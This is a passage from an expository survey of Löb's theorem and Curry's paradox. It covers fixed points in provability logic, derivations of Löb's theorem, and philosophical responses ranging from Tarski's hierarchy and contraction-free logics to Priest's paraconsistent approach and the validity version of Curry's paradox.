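The uniqueness of fixed points also depends on the derivability conditions. David Guaspari and Solovay showed that Rosser's predicates, which fail at least one of the conditions, may or may not have unique fixed points, depending on the construction. Visser found that another unusual provability predicate, due to Solomon Feferman, has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of them equivalent.

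### Curry's equation in two small models

At a single world that sees itself, □A is true exactly when A is, so such a world is a good model of truth, though GL does not allow it. If q is false there, p↔(□p→q) has no solution. If p is true, then □p is true and □p→q is false. If p is false, then □p is false and □p→q is true.

This is Curry's paradox. If q is true, the equation does have a solution, with p true. Assuming that a solution exists therefore implies q, whatever sentence q is. In the same world, p↔¬□p has no solution, like the liar, and p↔□p has two, like the truth-teller. Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, use a similar example, with two truth values and a □ that leaves both unchanged, to show that a notion of provability can lack a Gödel sentence.

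Now take two worlds, u and v, where u sees only v and v sees nothing. Let q be false at both.

| World | q | □p | □p→q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | false | true | false | false |
| u | false | false | true | true |

No world is accessible from v, so □p is true there whatever p is. Therefore □p→q is false at v, and p must be false. At u, □p depends only on the value of p at v, so □p is false, □p→q is true, and p must be true. This is the only solution, and it agrees with □q→q, which is also false at v and true at u. At u, p is true and □p is false, which cannot happen if □ means truth.

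In the one-world model, the value of p depends on itself, whereas in the two-world model it depends only on values further along a finite chain. In every finite model of GL, one can likewise determine p first at the worlds from which no world is accessible, then at those from which only such worlds are accessible, and so on. Two solutions of the same equation therefore agree at every world, and by Segerberg's theorem GL proves them equivalent.

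### What Boolos and Smoryński made of the theorem

The American philosopher and logician George Boolos wrote two standard books on provability logic, *The Unprovability of Consistency* (1979) and *The Logic of Provability* (1993). In the second he gives several reasons for finding Löb's theorem astonishing. One is that people easily confuse truth with provability. To someone who does, □A→A looks trivial for every A, even a false one, so it seems incredible that proving it should guarantee a proof of A. Such a person is in effect thinking of a possible world that is accessible from itself, where □A→A holds for every A.

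Boolos was also struck by how little Peano arithmetic proves about its own reliability, since it proves no reflection instance □A→A for a sentence A that it cannot prove. He cites the logician Rohit Parikh's remark that Peano arithmetic could not be more modest about its own veracity. In GL, □(□A→A) and □A are equivalent, so Peano arithmetic itself proves, for each sentence A, that the reflection instance for A is provable only if A is.

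Craig Smoryński's *Self-Reference and Modal Logic* (1985) approaches the theorem through fixed points. An equation such as p↔(□p→q) defines p *implicitly*, since only one sentence satisfies it, up to equivalence, while a formula such as □q→q defines p *explicitly*. Evert Beth proved that in ordinary predicate logic, anything that can be defined implicitly can also be defined explicitly. In 1978 Smoryński used the corresponding result for GL to prove that such equations have explicit solutions.

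Halbach and Visser give a version of his proof that uses *interpolation*, the property that if GL proves X→Y, then it also proves X→Z and Z→Y for some formula Z that contains only variables common to X and Y. Let r be a variable that does not occur in B(p).

1. Suppose □(p↔B(p)) and □(r↔B(r)). By uniqueness, □(p↔r). Since p occurs in B(p) only inside boxes, B(p)↔B(r).
2. So □(p↔B(p))∧B(p) implies □(r↔B(r))→B(r).
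3. The first of these formulas does not contain r and the second does not contain p. By interpolation there is a formula D, containing neither, that follows from the first and implies the second.
4. Put D in place of both p and r. If □(D↔B(D)), then B(D) implies D and D implies B(D). So GL proves □(D↔B(D))→(D↔B(D)).
5. This is the reflection instance for D↔B(D). By Löb's theorem, which holds for GL as well, GL proves D↔B(D).

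Here Löb's theorem is used to obtain a fixed point, whereas Löb used a fixed point to prove the theorem. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof also uses interpolation, and it can compute D from a suitable derivation.

### Löb's theorem from Gödel's

Löb's theorem yields the second incompleteness theorem. Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem for any sentence A by applying the second incompleteness theorem to T+¬A, the theory T with ¬A as an additional axiom.

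Suppose that T does not prove A. Then T+¬A is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. T can prove that T+¬A is inconsistent exactly when T proves A, so the consistency of T+¬A is equivalent in T to ¬□A. Hence T+¬A does not prove ¬□A, so T does not prove ¬A→¬□A, or equivalently □A→A. Thus if T proves □A→A, it proves A.

Logicians usually credit this argument to Kripke. Kreisel also published a proof of Löb's theorem in a 1974 monograph with Gaisi Takeuti. Smoryński pointed out in 1991 that Kreisel's provable Henkin sentence of 1953 foreshadows it, so Kreisel had come close to Löb's method before Löb found it.

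The argument uses Gödel's sentence for T+¬A instead of L, and a similar substitution is possible for truth. Under the assumption ¬A, Curry's sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" reduces to "this sentence is not true". This leads to the liar's contradiction, so we reject the assumption and conclude A. In classical logic, Curry's paradox is therefore the liar paradox carried out under the assumption ¬A. But deriving A this way depends on the classical rules for negation, which Curry's argument and Löb's original proof do not require.

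### Weaker assumptions

Löb's theorem does not need the full strength of D3. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, shows that D1 and D2 suffice together with a weaker condition, in which some number of boxes in front of a sentence implies some larger number. One example is □□A→□□□A. The proof then needs a longer version of Löb's sentence,

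L↔((□L∧□□L)→A).

Suppose □L and □□L. The weakened condition then gives □□□L, so L, □L and □□L are provable. Together they imply A, so □A holds, and the hypothesis □A→A gives A. This proves (□L∧□□L)→A and hence L. Applying D1 twice gives □L and □□L, and A follows.

The formalised theorem requires D3 in full, because De Jongh's derivation shows that Löb's axiom, □(□A→A)→□A, implies D3 given D1 and D2. A predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and only the weakened form of D3 still obeys Löb's theorem, but T does not prove every instance of the axiom for it.

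Kurahashi also replaces D2 with two weaker conditions. The first is that if T proves A↔B, then T proves □A↔□B. The second is that T proves □A∧□B→□(A∧B). Together with D3, these conditions still yield the second incompleteness theorem. Kurahashi obtains only a variant of Löb's theorem, with the stronger hypothesis that T proves □(A∧□X)→A for every sentence X.

Kumasaka and Kurahashi remove even more, since their structures need not have negation or "if". The structures have an order, which represents derivability, and separate operations for provability and refutability. For structures that have "and" and satisfy a counterpart of D2, they prove a version of Löb's theorem from one assumption about fixed points, that for every x there is a p equivalent to the refutability of "p and x". In arithmetic, with ¬A for x, this p is equivalent to □(p→A), a close relative of Löb's sentence.

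The converse fails, since Kumasaka and Kurahashi construct a structure in which their version of Löb's theorem holds but no element is equivalent to its own refutability. In GL, by contrast, Löb's axiom is enough to yield a solution to every equation that the fixed-point theorem covers.

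## What the parallel shows about truth, proof and logic (1979–2026)

Curry's argument uses the same rules for "if" as Löb's proof but ends in absurdity. The standard diagnosis is that the rules are sound and that Curry's premise about truth, the unrestricted T-schema, must be false because it leads to a proof of every sentence. Löb's proof makes no comparable assumption about provability, so its conclusion holds and limits which reflection instances T can prove.

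For arithmetic, part of this diagnosis is a theorem due to Alfred Tarski, which states that no arithmetical formula can consistently satisfy the T-schema. If a formula satisfied the schema in Peano arithmetic, the diagonal lemma would supply a Curry sentence for 0 = 1, and Curry's reasoning would prove 0 = 1. *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) derives the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency, one could construct a model of Peano arithmetic in which some arithmetical formula satisfies the T-schema, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

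Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages. A truth predicate Tr₁ applies to the sentences of arithmetic, Tr₂ applies to sentences that may also contain Tr₁, and so on. The T-schema for each predicate covers only sentences from lower levels. The schema for Tr₁ therefore does not cover a Curry sentence C that contains Tr₁, which blocks the inference from "C is true" to C. The hierarchy does not match English, which has only one word "true" that speakers apply to sentences containing that same word without sorting them into levels.

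### Changing the logic instead

Other philosophers keep the T-schema and revise the logic. Peter Geach warned in 1955 that a "queer sort of negation" would not be enough, because Curry's argument does not use negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn made the same point in 1979 against *paraconsistent* logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In several of these logics, the liar sentence does not make everything provable, but Curry's sentence does.

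The paradox returns easily in a three-valued logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz. Sentences have the value 0, ½ or 1, the value of ¬X is 1 minus that of X, and the value of X→Y is 1 − X + Y, capped at 1. The liar can then have the value ½, and so can Curry's sentence for a false A, because ½→0 has the value ½. But suppose X⇒A is defined as X→(X→A), and C is a sentence with the same value as C⇒A. If A is 0, then C⇒A is 1 when C is 0 or ½, and 0 when C is 1, so no value works for C. Moh Shaw-Kwei pointed out in 1954 that ⇒ obeys contraction even though → does not, and this is enough to revive the paradox.

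The surviving proposals reject different steps of the Santa Claus argument. The argument derives A from the supposition Tr⟨C⟩ at step 4, discharges that supposition to get Tr⟨C⟩→A at step 5, and derives A without it at step 8.

| Response | What fails | Step blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the T-schema | Passing from Tr⟨C⟩ to C | 2 |
| Strongly contraction-free | Using one supposition twice | 4 |
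| Weakly contraction-free | Conditional proof | 5 |
| Detachment-free | Modus ponens | 8 |

Elia Zardini, among others, defends the strongly contraction-free view, on which A follows from Tr⟨C⟩ taken twice but not from Tr⟨C⟩ taken once. Weakly contraction-free theorists, such as Hartry Field, accept step 4 but deny that it justifies step 5. Some of them appeal to impossible worlds. On their account, A follows from X if A is true at every possible world where X is true, but the conditional X→A may also depend on impossible worlds, so the conditional can fail even when A follows from X.

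Detachment-free theorists reach step 5 by contraction but reject modus ponens at the end. David Ripley defends this by arguing that even if it is incoherent to reject X, and incoherent to accept X while rejecting Y, one may still reject Y as long as one neither accepts nor rejects X. Jc Beall defended a weakly contraction-free theory in 2009 but had moved to a detachment-free one by 2015.

None of this has to affect Löb's theorem, because a theory can use a weaker logic for sentences containing "true" and keep classical logic for arithmetic, where Löb's proof still works.

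### Priest's case against Löb's proof

Graham Priest thinks Löb's proof should fail too. His Inference essay starts from a difference between truth and provability that the standard diagnosis overlooks. Those who restrict the T-schema hold that some of its instances are not true. But all the reflection instances of a sound theory are true, and Priest thinks they are true by the meaning of "prove". An axiom system is supposed to capture the truths of its subject, so there ought to be one for arithmetic that proves all its own reflection instances. By Löb's theorem, such a system would prove every sentence. If it does not, Löb's proof must fail in it, and given the parallel, Priest expects Curry's argument to fail for the same reason.

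He sees two principles that could be given up, contraction and modus ponens. Contraction looks more dubious, but he suspects that many standard results about numbers would be lost without it. Giving up modus ponens is more promising. Ordinary mathematics treats "if B, then A" as ¬B∨A. In a paraconsistent logic, B and ¬B can both hold while A does not. Then ¬B∨A also holds, so modus ponens would wrongly give A.

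Some axiomatic theories with such a logic prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and also some contradictions, but not every sentence. Let U be one of them, and let □ mean "provable in U". Priest reports that U proves all its own reflection instances, which have the form ¬□A∨A. If U proves A, it also proves ¬□A∨A. If U does not prove A, then ¬□A is an arithmetical truth, so U proves ¬□A and therefore ¬□A∨A.

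The same reasoning shows where Löb's proof fails. Choose an A that U does not prove, and let L be the sentence ¬□L∨A. If U did not prove L, then ¬□L would be true, so U would prove ¬□L and therefore L. So U does prove L. Then □L is true, and U proves that too. U therefore proves □L→A, L and □L, which are lines 9 to 11 of Löb's proof, and the proof fails only at line 12, which infers A by modus ponens.

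U now proves both Gödel's sentence G and its negation. It is harder to tell whether U proves Henkin's sentence H. If U proves H, then □H is true. If it does not, then ¬□H is true and U proves ¬H. This reasoning rules out neither case, so it leaves Henkin's question as open as it was in 1952. Priest wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether these theories prove H, and no later work seems to have settled it.

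This approach has serious drawbacks. According to Stewart Shapiro's *Incompleteness and inconsistency* (2002), a thorough *dialetheist*, someone who holds that some contradictions are true, must accept for a similar system that some number both is and is not the code of a derivation of the system's Gödel sentence. It follows that ordinary Peano arithmetic is inconsistent as well, which Shapiro calls "a bitter pill". Pleitz's *Paradoxes of expression* (2016) constructs a Curry-like paradox that threatens to make Priest's framework without modus ponens trivial after all. Zach Weber, though a sympathetic reader, wrote to *Inference* that he agreed both proofs should fail but disagreed about how to respond.

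U may also gain little by proving its reflection instances. The point of having □A→A is to pass from "A is provable" to A, and that step is modus ponens, which U lacks.

### Stronger theories and informal proof

A classical logician can reply to Priest without changing the logic. If T proves only truths, the logician can add its reflection instances as axioms, as with Peano arithmetic, and repeat the step for each enlarged theory, so that each new theory proves the reflection instances of the one before.

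This answers Priest's demand that the reflection instances be provable, unless he insists that a single theory prove all of its own instances. Classical logicians already had a reason not to expect this of a single theory, since by the first incompleteness theorem no consistent T proves every arithmetical truth. Priest grants that the unprovable reflection instances are, in one sense, another case of incompleteness. The hierarchy of theories is also easier to accept than Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates, because it does not require anyone to deny a reflection instance.

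Priest's appeal to the meaning of "prove" fits informal proof better than derivability in T, because nobody can establish a falsehood, while something derivable from false axioms can be false. Let K⟨A⟩ mean that one can know A, or that one can prove it in this informal sense. It seems undeniable that A follows from K⟨A⟩, and that one may assert K⟨A⟩ if one has proved A. With these two principles, one can prove A exactly as in Curry's argument, using a sentence equivalent to "if one can know this sentence, then A". This is a version of the *knower paradox*, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague, and independently John Myhill, published in 1960.

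We cannot dismiss the knower paradox by pointing out that some theory fails to prove its reflection instances, because the step from K⟨A⟩ to A is part of the concept of knowledge. The paradox does not count against Löb's proof either, because □ stands for derivability from a particular list of axioms, and the meaning of "derivable" does not guarantee that those axioms are true.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

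Some of what Priest wants is available in classical logic. Whittle's *Proving Unprovability* (2017) extends a given theory with a predicate Pr, intended to mean "provable in the extended theory". Its rules allow inferring Pr⟨A⟩ from A and ¬Pr⟨A⟩ from ¬A. An axiom states that whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable.

The extended theory proves its own consistency. Since it proves ¬⊥, it proves ¬Pr⟨⊥⟩. By the axiom, if some sentence and its negation were both provable, ⊥ would be provable too. So no sentence is provable together with its negation. Whittle shows that the extended theory proves only truths if the original theory does.

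This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because Pr satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. Löb's theorem also fails for Pr, since the theory proves Pr⟨⊥⟩→⊥ but not ⊥. More generally, the theory proves the reflection instance for every sentence it proves or refutes, but it cannot prove every reflection instance. Let R be a sentence equivalent to ¬Pr⟨R⟩. The instance Pr⟨R⟩→R then amounts to Pr⟨R⟩→¬Pr⟨R⟩, which implies ¬Pr⟨R⟩ and therefore R. If the theory proved this instance, it would prove R, and D1 would give Pr⟨R⟩, contradicting ¬Pr⟨R⟩.

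One may object that Pr does not express provability, since the same rules and axiom hold if Pr means a certain kind of truth. Whittle replies that Pr means provability because he introduced it with that meaning, and that few mathematical theories admit only their intended interpretation. This revives the disagreement between Henkin and Kreisel over when a formula expresses provability. Whittle defends the loss of D3 by pointing to theories of truth. In Saul Kripke's theory, whenever A is true, so is Tr⟨A⟩, but the conditional Tr⟨A⟩→Tr⟨Tr⟨A⟩⟩ is not always true. Logicians do not conclude from this that Kripke's languages lack a truth predicate.

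But the extended theory still cannot prove the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, where □ now stands for derivability in that theory. If it could, it would be inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. So the theory cannot prove that Pr and □ apply to the same sentences, though in fact they do.

### Validity in place of truth

Another version of Curry's paradox brings the two subjects closer together. Beall and Murzi (2011), in *Two flavors of Curry's paradox*, a paper published in 2013, replace truth with validity. Let Val(X, Y) mean that the argument from X to Y is valid. They propose two rules:

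- **Validity proof (VP).** If Y follows from X, one may assert Val(X, Y).
- **Validity detachment (VD).** Y follows from X together with Val(X, Y).

Let V be a sentence equivalent to "the argument from V to A is valid".

1. V↔Val(V, A), by the choice of V.
2. Suppose V.
3. Val(V, A), from 1 and 2.
4. A, from 2 and 3 by VD.
5. Steps 2–4 show that A follows from V. So Val(V, A), by VP.
6. V, from 1 and 5.
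7. A, from 5 and 6 by VD.

This is the Santa Claus argument with VP in place of conditional proof and VD in place of modus ponens. It is awkward for anyone who blocks the original at step 5, because it is harder to deny that the argument from X to Y is valid whenever Y follows from X than to deny that "if X, then Y" is then assertable. Beall and Murzi suggest that the most natural remedy for both arguments is to reject contraction, the rule that lets an assumption used twice count as an assumption used once. They admit that this "defies belief" if a valid argument is one that preserves truth, since a true premise stays true however often one uses it. It is easier to accept if premises are resources that a proof uses up. But proofs of accepted theorems, such as Cantor's, also rely on contraction, and its opponents must explain why those uses are safe.

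### Reading "valid" as "provable in T"

In *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, Field (2017) argues that no reading of "valid" makes both rules acceptable. Suppose Val(X, Y) means that Y is derivable in T from X, that is, □(X→Y). VP then holds by D1. VD would require T to prove Y from X and □(X→Y). If X is a tautology, this becomes the step from □Y to Y, so VD would give T every instance of its own reflection schema.

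What remains of the paradox without VD is Löb's theorem. V is now equivalent to □(V→A), the relative of Löb's sentence that Kumasaka and Kurahashi use in their abstract version. Assume only that T proves □A→A, and reason in T:

1. Suppose V. Then □(V→A).
2. By D3, □□(V→A). Since □(V→A) is equivalent to V, D1 and D2 turn this into □V.
3. From 1 and 2, by D2, □A.
4. By the assumption □A→A, A.
5. So V→A, without the supposition.
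6. By D1, □(V→A), which is equivalent to V. So V.
7. From 5 and 6, A.

The paradoxical argument used VD to infer A directly from V and Val(V, A). Here the same premises yield only □A, and inferring A from it requires one instance of reflection, □A → A, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

If we reason instead in a stronger theory T* that proves T sound, while "valid" still means derivable in T, then VD holds but VP fails, because T* proves things that T does not. Field finds this reading attractive. He suggests that our informal reasoning may match some formal theory, but one so complicated that we could never recognise it as a correct description of that reasoning. Any predicate that we can recognise as a validity predicate would then describe a weaker theory.

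Field also disputes an argument for VD. Beall and Murzi combine their rules into the schema that one may assert Val(X, Y) if and only if Y follows from X. Field objects that the schema covers only what follows once we have *established* that an argument is valid, while step 4 of the paradox applies VD to a supposition.

If "valid" instead means "necessarily preserves truth", the paradox is about truth, and Field expects any adequate solution to the paradoxes of truth to work for it too. He concludes that validity gives no new reason to abandon contraction on either reading.

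### Must validity obey both rules?

Beall and Murzi had anticipated the comparison with Gödel and did not find it convincing enough. In their view, a predicate that fails VP or VD does not express what follows from what. They argue that we evidently do talk about validity, so saying that no predicate can express it would be refusing to explain the facts. Murzi and Rossi (2021) likewise defend validity governed by both rules as a legitimate notion that exposes limits on what theories with contraction and the other usual structural rules can express. Meadows (2014), in *Fixed Points for Consequence Relations*, also treats the paradox as a special case that leaves fewer ways to respond than paradoxes about truth do.

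Field's derivations show that provability in T cannot obey both rules, but they leave open whether another notion of validity does. Anyone who believes in such a notion must say what it is, and cannot support it with mathematical examples, because derivability from fixed axioms always violates one rule or the other. So does every definition of validity in set theory that extends validity in ordinary predicate logic.

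One can also divide validity into a hierarchy of notions, Val₀, Val₁ and so on. Each notion can obey VP and VD if one states the conclusions of those rules using the next notion up. Field thinks this would damage our reasoning far less than dividing truth into levels.

In their June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Curry's paradox, Lionel Shapiro and Beall report progress on the validity version but no agreed solution. If validity must obey VP, and Y must follow from X whenever one may assert Val(X, Y), then a logical response has to give up either contraction for assumptions or *transitivity*, the principle that lets one chain valid arguments together.

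Even these responses face a further paradox. Besides arguments from sentences to sentences, logicians study *meta-inferences*, which lead from the validity of some arguments to the validity of others. In 2023 Brian Porter constructed a Curry paradox for a predicate expressing the validity of meta-inferences, and showed that neither abandoning contraction nor abandoning transitivity for ordinary arguments resolves it. The construction can be repeated at every higher level of meta-inference. Later discussion has partly concerned whether a solution must treat all these levels alike.
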